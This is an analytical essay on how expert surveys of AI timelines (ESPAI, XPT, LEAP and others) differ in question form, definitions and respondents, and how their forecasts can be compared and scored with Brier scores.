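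Analysts could avoid this by replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same results as the geometric mean of odds with probabilities below about 10% raised to 10% and those above about 90% lowered to 90%. This treatment seems strange for a survey that asked half of its respondents about exactly those two probabilities.

Because so much depends on these choices, Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% date alone and suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates together. Giving both conveys the respondents' uncertainty, but the 80% date changes most with the method, and for FAOL it is the furthest from any year the survey named.

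### Averaging the two forms

The combined 2023 date for HLMI is 2047, between the fixed-probabilities group's 2040 and the fixed-years group's 2057. It comes from weighting the two question forms equally, though nothing about the survey makes 2047 the natural choice. More weight on either form would move the date toward that group's answer.

Grace and colleagues weighted the two question forms equally in 2016 because research on forecasting offered no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Using only one form would mean discarding half of the answers without good reason. Equal weights also give readers a single usable figure, and because the weights stay the same from round to round, a change in the date doesn't come from a change in the mix of questions.

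The combined date matches neither group's view. Linear interpolation between the fixed-years group's mean answers gives about a 39% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years after the survey. For the average to be 50%, the other group's figure must be about 61%. One half of the researchers therefore put HLMI by 2047 well below even odds and the other half well above, although a reader who sees "50% by 2047" would reasonably think that AI researchers, on average, consider it as likely as not by then.

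The confidence interval on the ESPAI's graphs doesn't show this disagreement either. The team calculates it by repeatedly resampling the respondents and recalculating the curve, so it measures how much the result might vary if a different set of researchers answered the same questions with the same named years. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the gap between 2040 and 2057.

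Adamczewski, who supports averaging, argues that anyone who objects to pooling HLMI with FAOL should also object to pooling the two forms. Grace and colleagues plotted separate HLMI curves for the two forms in the supplementary material of both the 2016 paper and the 2023 preprint, so Adamczewski overstates the case in saying that earlier authors never presented the forms separately. But both abstracts give only the combined date.

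## When can surveys that named different years be compared?

Two headline dates can be compared directly if the surveys asked similar people about the same event under the same conditions. Few pairs of published dates meet these requirements, and dates from surveys since the end of 2024 range from 2033 to 2098. Naming different years is often a smaller problem, because an analyst can read other years off a probability curve if they aren't far beyond the last year named.

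The table lists the main surveys in the order they were conducted, including two not mentioned earlier. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran for four months in 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In a 2023 post, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, report the answers to two different questions about advanced AI. The second survey went to people attending a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

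| Survey and fieldwork | Respondents | Event | Years or probabilities named | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, May–June 2016 | 352 authors, two venues | HLMI; FAOL | Both forms; 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI; 10%, 50% and 90% | 2061; about 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, autumn 2019 and March 2020 | 289 authors, two venues | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | Both forms; 10, 20 and 50 years; 10%, 50% and 90% | 2060 |
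| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 panel | 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI | HLMI | As in 2016 | 2076 |
| ESPAI, June–August 2022 | 738 authors, two venues | HLMI; FAOL | As in 2016 | 2060; 2164 |
| XPT, to October 2022 | About 33 superforecasters; about 24 experts | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 5%, 50% and 95% | 2060; 2046 |
| XPT, to October 2022 | About 30 superforecasters; about 14 experts | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | About 2077; about 2056 (straight lines) |
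| ESPAI, October 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | HLMI; FAOL | Both forms; 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL; 10%, 50% and 90% | 2047; 2116 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 1,580 authors, six venues | HLMI; FAOL | As in 2023 | 2042; 2098 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people | AI could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 50%, and optionally 25% | 2033 |
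| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Chance before 2100, then the year if it happens | 2050; 2047 (both conditional) |

### Calendar years and rolling horizons

"In ten years" meant 2026 in the 2016 ESPAI and 2034 in the 2024 round, whereas a calendar year such as 2050 gets closer with each round. Answers can therefore change between rounds even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that at the end of 2023 someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, which is about 2.9% a year if the yearly chance is constant. If AGI hasn't arrived three years later and the person still thinks the chance is 2.9% a year, their answer for the end of 2035 falls to about 23%, because only nine years are left. Their answer for "within ten years" is 26% both times.

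The 50% date moves too, from 2047 to 2050, because this person always puts it about 23 years away. If two surveys three years apart both report 2047, people who think this way must have shortened their expected wait by three years.

Someone who expects AGI in a particular period will show a different pattern. Suppose a second person is sure AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2050 and thinks every year in that period is equally likely.

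| Question | Constant yearly chance: end of 2023, end of 2026 | Evenly spread over 2031–2050: end of 2023, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 30%, 23% | 25%, 25% |
| Chance within ten years | 26%, 26% | 15%, 30% |
| 50% date | 2047, 2050 | 2040, 2040 |

In a survey with rolling horizons, the second person's answer for "within ten years" doubles, which would look like a dramatic change of opinion. So with either way of naming years, some people with stable beliefs will change their answers.

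If the whole earlier curve is available, an analyst can calculate what an unchanged opinion should look like in the later survey. If s is the date of the later survey and the event hasn't happened by then, the expected answer for year t is

(F(t) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − F(s)).

For the first person, F is 8.5% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2035, so the formula gives 21.5 ÷ 91.5, or about 23%.

The same calculation works for published results. In 2023, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, researchers with the same opinion should then give it a 44% chance by 2047, and their 50% date should be somewhat later. The correction is small over one or two years. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, it would have made the 50% date for HLMI slightly later, but the date reported in 2024 was five years earlier than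 the one reported in 2023.

### Deadlines, conditions and adoption

"By 2035" could mean by the start of the year or by its end. For someone who puts the chance of AGI at about 3% a year, the extra twelve months add only roughly two percentage points. The difference is much larger for people who expect AGI soon. For example, someone might say at the end of 2026 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they assume a constant yearly chance, they should give 16% for the start of 2028 and 29% for the end.

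The conditions attached to a question can make a larger difference. The ESPAI's HLMI date is conditional on science continuing without major disruption, and people who quote the date often leave this out. A respondent who gave HLMI a 50% chance before 2047 under that condition, but saw a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, would give it only a 40% chance overall.

LEAP's date is also conditional, because it applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% turns these into overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the overall 50% date at about 2057, which is better to compare with another survey's 50% date. This figure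 is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The institute does not report a similar range of dates for the superforecasters, but their overall 50% date must also be later than the published 2047.

Panelists also had to predict one another's judgment, much as the XPT's forecasters had to predict Bostrom's. Readers can easily mistake a forecast of what people will agree on for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with the earlier LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and later corrected its report.

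Surveys also differ in whether they ask what machines could do or what people will use them for. The ESPAI and the survey of AI safety leaders told respondents to think about feasibility. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

A survey that followed the XPT gives some idea of how much this distinction can matter. Respondents estimated the chance of two developments by 2070. One was AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. The other was "transformative AI", defined as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI. The experts' medians were 25% and 16%. Many respondents evidently thought AI might be able to do all human work long before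 it caused such fast growth, or without ever causing it.

### The wording of the event

The follow-up survey also shows that changing the definition of AGI can affect answers more than adding two decades. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered the follow-up gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about a 75% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 43% for 2070. When the follow-up asked about AGI by 2070 under the stricter definition, the median was 13%. Moving the year from 2050 to 2070 should have raised the answer by about 22 points, and the change of definition seems to have lowered it by about 30.

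The experts' answers show the same pattern. They gave Bostrom's affirmation a 45.5% chance by 2050, but the stricter AGI only a 25% chance by 2070.

The definition may not explain all of this. The follow-up had no incentives for accuracy and no team discussion, and 78 superforecasters answered it, but at most 31 of them had answered the tournament question. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on the straight line, because if Bostrom's affirmation and the stricter AGI were the same event, a consistent group's answer for 2070 couldn't be lower than its answer for 2050.

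Labels may affect answers even when the definitions match. The follow-up asked again about growth above 15%, but with the year 2100 and without the words "transformative AI". Moving a deadline 30 years later can't make an event less likely to happen by then, yet the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3% and the experts' fell from 16% to 10%. With 78 superforecasters and 58 experts answering each question, the drop is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply. The term "transformative AI" may have made people think of ways growth could accelerate, or people may have made up both answers on the spot.

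One survey's definition can be stricter than another's in some ways and looser in others. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but only in occupations that are mainly non-physical. In the survey of AI safety leaders, AGI has to cover physical work as well, but can leave out almost 10% of roles. One of those leaders said that a question about computer jobs alone would have made their answers one to three years earlier.

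Even a single report can describe one event in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 round compares AGI with the 90th percentile of professionals in the main text, but with "top human performance" in a footnote. Readers who relied on the footnote would think the experts had given a date for a harder achievement.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The ESPAI has the clearest example of how wording affects answers. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2023, asking about FAOL instead of HLMI moved the date by 69 years, far more than they allow for framing within one definition. The gap between HLMI and FAOL dates has been large in every round.

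| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Years until FAOL ÷ years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2016 FAOL date is approximate because the paper's abstract gives it as 120 years away. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has narrowed since 2022, mainly because both events now seem closer. Relative to the predicted number of years until HLMI, the gap has widened slightly in each round.

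The order of the dates is also odd. Grace and colleagues reason that once machines can do every task, full automation of labor should already be feasible or be close. People might therefore expect FAOL slightly before HLMI or at about the same time, rather than half a century later. According to Portfolio.hu, the ESPAI team still finds the size of the gap unclear in the 2024 results and suggests that differences in definitions and questions may partly explain it.

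Only the HLMI question tells people to assume undisrupted science, but this can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers. Suppose the two groups given the 2023 fixed-years form agreed about everything except that the FAOL group allowed for a disruption, after which full automation would be impossible. The median for 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. To produce that difference, the FAOL group would have to think science had only a 7% chance of continuing undisrupted for 20 years, and hardly any researcher can be that pessimistic.

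The occupation questions that come before the FAOL question are a better candidate. Working through jobs such as surgery could remind people of obstacles they overlook when they read "every task". An experiment could test this by asking half of the respondents the same occupation questions before the HLMI question.

Adamczewski's date of 2073 comes from pooling the two sets of answers. The case for pooling is that the two questions describe almost the same thing. Someone who reports only HLMI in effect chooses the wording that gives the earlier date and discards the answers of hundreds of researchers who read the other wording. Pooling also shows that the evidence is less settled than a date of 2047 suggests.

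The case against pooling the answers is that the questions aren't quite the same. They have different instructions, follow different earlier questions and name different last years, and nobody answered a question about the pooled event. Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL in 2023, so each FAOL answer counts for more than twice as much as each HLMI answer. The average would also include an error from the FAOL dates if they are late because thinking about surgeons misled people, or from the HLMI dates if thinking about surgeons corrected an error.

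Pooling is defensible for a single summary of what AI researchers believe, but it is a poor choice for comparing surveys because no other survey in the table has a date for the same mixture. It is safer to compare HLMI with HLMI and FAOL with FAOL. Between 2022 and 2024, the predicted time until HLMI fell from 38 years to 18, and the predicted time until FAOL fell from 142 years to 74. Both roughly halved, so the two questions show fairly similar proportional shifts in opinion even though they produce different dates.

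### A change of opinion or a change of respondents

Forecast dates can differ between surveys because people changed their minds, different people answered, or the question changed. These causes are hard to separate, as in the surveys from 2016 and 2019.

Zhang and colleagues got a 50% date of 2060 from the researchers they contacted for the first time in 2019. They combined the answers by taking the median of each parameter of people's fitted curves. When they processed the 2016 answers in the same way, they got 2058, so opinion seems to have moved two years later, though they found no significant difference between the two surveys. Comparing 2060 with the published 2016 date of 2061 would make opinion seem to have moved one year earlier, but the answers behind that date were combined differently.

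The question had changed as well. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the original questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their definition was easier to meet, so it should have produced an earlier date. It didn't, which might mean that researchers had become slightly more pessimistic, or only that respondents paid little attention to the definition.

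Comparing the answers of the 49 people who responded in both years avoids these problems, because each of them answered the original HLMI question both times. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. If they assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, about three of those 14 years would come from the three years between the surveys. The other 11 would be a real move towards later dates, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and with 49 people a few large revisions could have caused it.

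The panel wasn't typical of the 2016 respondents either. Only 14% of those who answered again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers educated in Asia had tended to give earlier dates. This difference can't create a change of opinion within the panel, but it means the panel's date of 2076 shouldn't be compared with another survey's date as if it represented the whole field.

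Later ESPAI rounds, by contrast, are much larger and repeat almost all the questions, but different people answer them. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while AI Impacts went from inviting authors at two venues to six. Researchers from the added venues may already have had different expectations. Comparing only respondents from the two original venues would show how much of the shift this explains.

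The 2023 and 2024 rounds are easier to compare because both drew on the same six venues. In about 14 months, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 18 years earlier. But recruiting from the same venues can reach a different group over time. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies publish less and less at those venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, underrepresenting them would make the 2024 forecast too late and the measured change too small.

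LEAP comes closest to isolating a change of opinion. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how great AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The people, the scale and the named year were the same, and less time remained until 2040, which should if anything have lowered the answers. If a panel of this size answered the ESPAI's HLMI question every year, the results would settle most of the doubts about the ESPAI's trend.

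### A test for two headline dates

A reader who wants to know whether two dates show a real difference of opinion can ask five questions.

1. Is the event the same? Check which tasks it includes, how well machines must do them, at what cost, and whether they must be in use.
2. Does either date depend on a condition, such as undisrupted science or arrival before 2100? If so, convert it to an overall date or mention the condition.
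3. Did respondents name the year themselves, or did an analyst work it out from probabilities? The form of the question alone can double the distance to the date, and a date far beyond the last named year depends on the fitted curve.
4. How much time passed between the surveys? Work out what an unchanged opinion would give at the later date.
5. Are the respondents the same people, or did the researchers at least choose them in the same way?

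For example, the AI safety leaders' year was 2033 and the LEAP experts' was 2050. The surveys were about three months apart and respondents named the year in both, so the third and fourth questions cause little difficulty. LEAP's condition causes more, because removing it changes 2050 to about 2057 and widens the gap from 17 years to 24.

The definitions don't obviously explain the gap, since LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Its higher standard of performance and its requirement that most panelists agree that AGI exists should make the date later, but they would have to add a great many years to explain the gap. The gap is most likely due to differences in who answered. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its risks, so they are more likely to be invited to a meeting of AI safety leaders.

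## Which way of asking has come closer to what happened?

Nobody has shown that either form of the question gives more accurate dates for AI. In studies of questions with known answers, each form has some advantages. The ten-year answers from the 2016 ESPAI covered the period to mid-2026, and the results could favour either form, depending on which of the survey's milestones were feasible by then.

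### Questions with known answers

Researchers can test the two forms on quantities whose true values they know or soon will. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment comparing them. In one method, people saw a fixed probability on a wheel and gave the matching value, and in the other they saw a fixed value and gave the probability. The second method, equivalent to naming the years, had a "slight but consistent" advantage. Its estimates were more accurate and more precise, and people contradicted themselves less often. It was slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

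A larger study favours fixed probabilities, but for a different purpose. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to answer five sets of six forecasting questions. One question asked for the dollar's value in rubles on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-probabilities form, people gave a value for each of the probabilities 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other form, they divided 100% among five ranges, from less than 80 rubles to 95 or more.

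The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last rounds of forecasting was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and only 0.26 with fixed ranges, so the fixed-probabilities form is better at identifying who forecasts well. It is hard to tell from the study which form's answers were closer to the truth, because it used a different scoring rule for each. People also made more mistakes with fixed probabilities. Some gave values that went down as the probability went up, which is impossible.

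Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge tested a third method in a 2010 paper. They divided the range of possible answers into intervals, asked people to give a probability for each one, and calculated a 90% range from these probabilities. In three experiments, people were less overconfident this way than when they stated a 90% range directly, probably because they had to consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. But the method improved the width of the range, while the dispute about HLMI is mainly about the middle of the curve.

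Thomas Wallsten, one of the psychologists whose work Grace and colleagues cite on the two forms, co-supervised a dissertation that is closer to the subject of AI timelines because it deals with questions about when an event will happen. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* compares asking everyone about the same dates with asking each person about randomly chosen ones, though it doesn't compare fixed years with fixed probabilities. The same dates worked better for individual forecasts, but random dates gave a more accurate group forecast, possibly because the errors that come from any particular set of dates then partly cancel out.

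The dissertation also found that gamma curves fitted people's answers more closely than exponential curves, which assume a constant yearly chance, but they predicted events less well. The gamma curves are more flexible and seem to have fitted noise in the answers. The ESPAI fits gamma curves to three answers per person, so it may have the same problem. When an event happened long after the last date in the question, accuracy depended heavily on which curve was fitted, and the dissertation warns against reading forecasts that far out as the crowd's belief.

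These findings apply only partly to AI timelines. An exchange rate will have some value on 31 May, and most people can look up roughly what it was last month, whereas HLMI may never arrive and nobody has seen anything like it arrive before. The advantage that Abbas and colleagues found for fixed values was also slight, while the two forms of the HLMI question produce dates 17 years apart. Something besides the usual small differences between methods must be causing that gap, and an experiment on ordinary quantities can't show which of the two dates it distorts.

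### The Brier score

The best test would use forecasts about AI itself. The usual measure for a forecast of whether something will happen is the Brier score, which Metaculus describes as the mean squared error of a forecast. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

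The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a person who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so the best strategy is to make the first term zero by saying exactly q.

For example, one of the 2016 ESPAI's 32 milestones was for AI to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with internet access. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fixed-probabilities group's median answer was that the chance would reach 90% in 10 years, while the fixed-years group's median answer was a 50% chance within 10 years. AI has reached this milestone, so the first group scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If AI had not reached it, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.25.

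### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the milestones before the ten years were up. None of the years named in the other form had arrived, so Levermore (2023) used only the fixed-probabilities answers. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year. Levermore therefore treated anything that AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, as feasible a year earlier, at five and a half years.

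By this standard, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and Levermore estimated from the answers that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if the dates had been closer by the same factor. In 2016, individual dates for HLMI were about 1.4 times as far away in the fixed-years form, so these scores are weak evidence that the fixed-probabilities form did better over the first few years.

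This evidence is weak for two reasons. First, Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest one in the question, so moving a 50% date from five years to six cut the chance from 50% to 10%. Second, a score of 0.21 is not impressive, because someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI had reached, would have scored the same. That person would have needed to know the overall share in advance, but not which tasks were harder.

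Since the end of June 2026, it has been possible to score an answer from each form of the question, but nobody seems to have published the scores yet. There is a good reason to wait a little, because a task that a lab first does in early 2027 may already have been feasible in mid-2026 under the survey's definition.

The two forms can already be partly scored without fitted curves. For 24 of the 32 milestones, one of the fixed-probabilities group's three median answers was exactly 10 years, so the probability attached to that answer can be compared directly with the fixed-years group's probability for 10 years. The fixed-years probability was lower for 15 of these milestones, the same for five and higher for four. Levermore also noticed that the difference wasn't universal, though one of the five milestones Levermore lists as later in the fixed-years form, transcribing speech, was earlier.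 The fixed-years group gave it a 65% chance within ten years, compared with 50% in the fixed-probabilities form.

Levermore judged that AI had reached eight of the 24 by February 2023, and these still count in 2026. The other 16 need to be judged again. The table gives the average Brier scores for the eight, and for all 24 under the two most extreme assumptions about the other 16.

| Milestones scored at ten years | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
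|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 that AI had reached by February 2023 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All 24, if none of the other 16 was feasible by mid-2026 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| All 24, if all of the other 16 were feasible by mid-2026 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

What happened falls between the last two rows, and which way of asking came closer changes over time. Most of the difference comes from a few milestones on which the two groups strongly disagreed.

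| Milestone | Chance within ten years, fixed-probabilities form | Chance within ten years, fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 90% | 40% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 90% | 40% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 90% | 55% |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 50% | 20% |
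| Play a random computer game as well as a novice, after under ten minutes of play | 50% | 25% |

If telephone banking, the Atari task and the physical laws were feasible by mid-2026 and none of the other 13 were, the fixed-probabilities form would already be ahead, by 0.23 to 0.25. AI has improved so much since early 2023 that Levermore's old verdicts are a poor guide to the final result. But some of the remaining tasks are hard to judge because labs may not have tried them. For example, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within six years, and Levermore found no system that had done so. A leading lab could perhaps have built one if it had made this a priority.

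Even a complete scoring would not settle which form of the question is more accurate. Progress in language models affected many of the milestones at once, so 24 milestones provide much less evidence than 24 unrelated events would. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of milestones AI had reached was 7 to 15, and judging a few of them differently could change which form looks more accurate.

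### Milestones that came early

The most striking forecasting failures in these surveys are in mathematics. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve long-standing unsolved problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The combined answer was 27 years, the longest for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

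The 2016 respondents had been just as cautious about an easier kind of mathematics, in which AI would routinely prove theorems fit for a top journal, including choosing what to prove. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50, while the fixed-years group gave it 5% and 40%. If it was feasible by mid-2026, the 10-year forecasts score 0.81 for the fixed-probabilities group and 0.90 for the fixed-years group, both very poor.

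It isn't obvious whether AI has met that standard. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous. Proving a theorem that somebody else has chosen also isn't enough to meet the 2016 milestone.

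Counting only the milestones that AI has reached will nearly always favor the form with the earlier dates, even if its dates are far too early on the whole. For an event that has happened, the Brier score is (1 − p)², so whoever gave the higher probability always gets the better score. Such cases therefore don't show that the fixed-probabilities form, which usually gives earlier dates, is better. It is well ahead on the eight milestones in the first row of the table, but would be well behind on all 24 if AI had reached none of the others by mid-2026.

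This bias is easy to introduce without noticing, because it makes the news when AI solves a Millennium Prize problem but not when it fails to fold a shirt. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the EA Forum version of Levermore's article, dismissed the 2022 ESPAI's milestone forecasts as worthless because ChatGPT could do several tasks within months that researchers had put five years away. These examples are damaging, but they are the ones a critic would naturally pick. A fair test must also include the tasks that researchers expected AI to do by now but that it still can't.

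The remedy is to choose the milestones and the horizon before looking at the results, then score every milestone at that horizon, whether or not AI has reached it. This is also a reason to prefer the Brier score to a comparison of predicted and actual dates, which leaves out any milestone AI hasn't reached yet. The forecaster in *Hurtling through 2026* did something similar by reviewing all ten of the January predictions instead of only the one that seemed to have failed.

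In their simulations of the form with fixed ranges, Zhu and colleagues found that when an outcome was far from what people expected, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score. Someone who said in 2023 that AI would certainly solve a Millennium Prize problem within three years deserves credit for that answer, but the answer is weak evidence that their other dates are reliable.

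### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Most of the questions named a date and asked for a score or an amount, so they resembled fixed-years questions but didn't ask for probabilities.

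| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
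| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath look almost perfect, in large part because some people answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. An earlier review, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, points out that this score was already above the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement. Their median forecast was therefore at least 16 points too low.

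The survey also asked how likely it was that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With only three questions, this could easily be bad luck. Nobody answered these questions in the other form, so the two forms can't be compared here.

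The revenue question shows how a number in a question might affect the answers. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on outdated numbers for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result but still much too low, so the outdated number explains only a small part of the error.

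These forecasters underestimated AI in some respects, but they expected higher scores on SWE-Bench Verified than AI achieved and far more public concern than there was. The scenario AI 2027 was also too fast, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace its scenario described. So short-range evidence gives no general reason to choose whichever form of question produces earlier dates.

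### What the record can tell us about HLMI

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence of who is right about HLMI. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Both groups can predict test scores correctly but disagree about how much the scores matter, since a model can do very well on self-contained problems and still be unable to run a research project. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well.

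Forecasts of HLMI itself provide little evidence so far about which way of asking is more accurate. In 2016, the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and the fixed-probabilities group gave it a 10% chance within 15 years. HLMI had not arrived by mid-2026, so both groups score 0.01 or better, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

The 2023 answers will provide a somewhat better test in October 2033, ten years after the survey. The fixed-years group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, and the fixed-probabilities group's answers imply about 23%. If HLMI has arrived, the evidence will favour the fixed-probabilities form by about 2.3 to 1 (23% against 10%). If it hasn't, the evidence will favour the fixed-years form by about 1.2 to 1 (90% against 77%). Neither result would come close to settling the question, because HLMI can arrive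 only once.

There are more milestones, but they are an imperfect substitute for HLMI, whose date depends on the last task that machines master. The mathematics results are strong evidence that researchers' dates for some intellectual tasks were much too late under both ways of asking. They are weaker evidence about physical work such as installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to do in 17 years, a decade sooner than solving a Millennium Prize problem.

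## How should a timeline question be written so that its results can be compared?

No wording is neutral, so survey teams need more than a well-chosen question to make their results comparable. They can keep the wording the same from round to round, ask the question in more than one way to measure how much the wording changes the answers, and publish enough detail for others to redo the comparison. Each of these steps has a drawback, usually that it takes more of respondents' time or makes the results less precise.

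### One form or both

Using both forms halves the number of people who answer each one, but the loss of precision is modest. Among AI researchers in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, answers about 2034 had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. With that spread, the average of 300 answers to one form would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the average of 150 would have a standard error of 2.6. Answers to the two forms of the ESPAI's HLMI question differed by 20 points at the 20-year mark. A survey with only one form would have a precise average but could not show whether the other form would give a very different one.

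Asking each person both forms of the question would avoid halving the sample and show whether individuals contradict themselves, but the first answer would affect the second. Someone who has just named 2045 as their 50% date will probably say about 50% when asked for the probability by 2045, whatever they would have said otherwise. The ESPAI avoids this by keeping each person in one form throughout. A reasonable compromise is to do the same for the main questions, then give a random subset the other form at the end. The headline results would use only the first answers, and the second answers would be used to measure contradictions.

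A survey must separate the two groups from the first page onward. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, everyone first said when AI would more likely than not have each of eight capacities, including subjective experience, choosing from 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". The fixed-probabilities group had therefore already seen the years that the other group was about to get, and had placed its own 50% date among them. This may be one reason the two forms gave such similar dates.

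### Dates, horizons and "never"

Calendar dates are better than horizons for most purposes. Everyone answers about the same deadline even if the survey stays open for months, policymakers can use the date directly, and researchers can score the forecast once the date passes. However, the date is closer in each new round, so analysts have to allow for the time that has passed. A team that repeats its survey should keep the old dates and add a later one whenever an early one expires.

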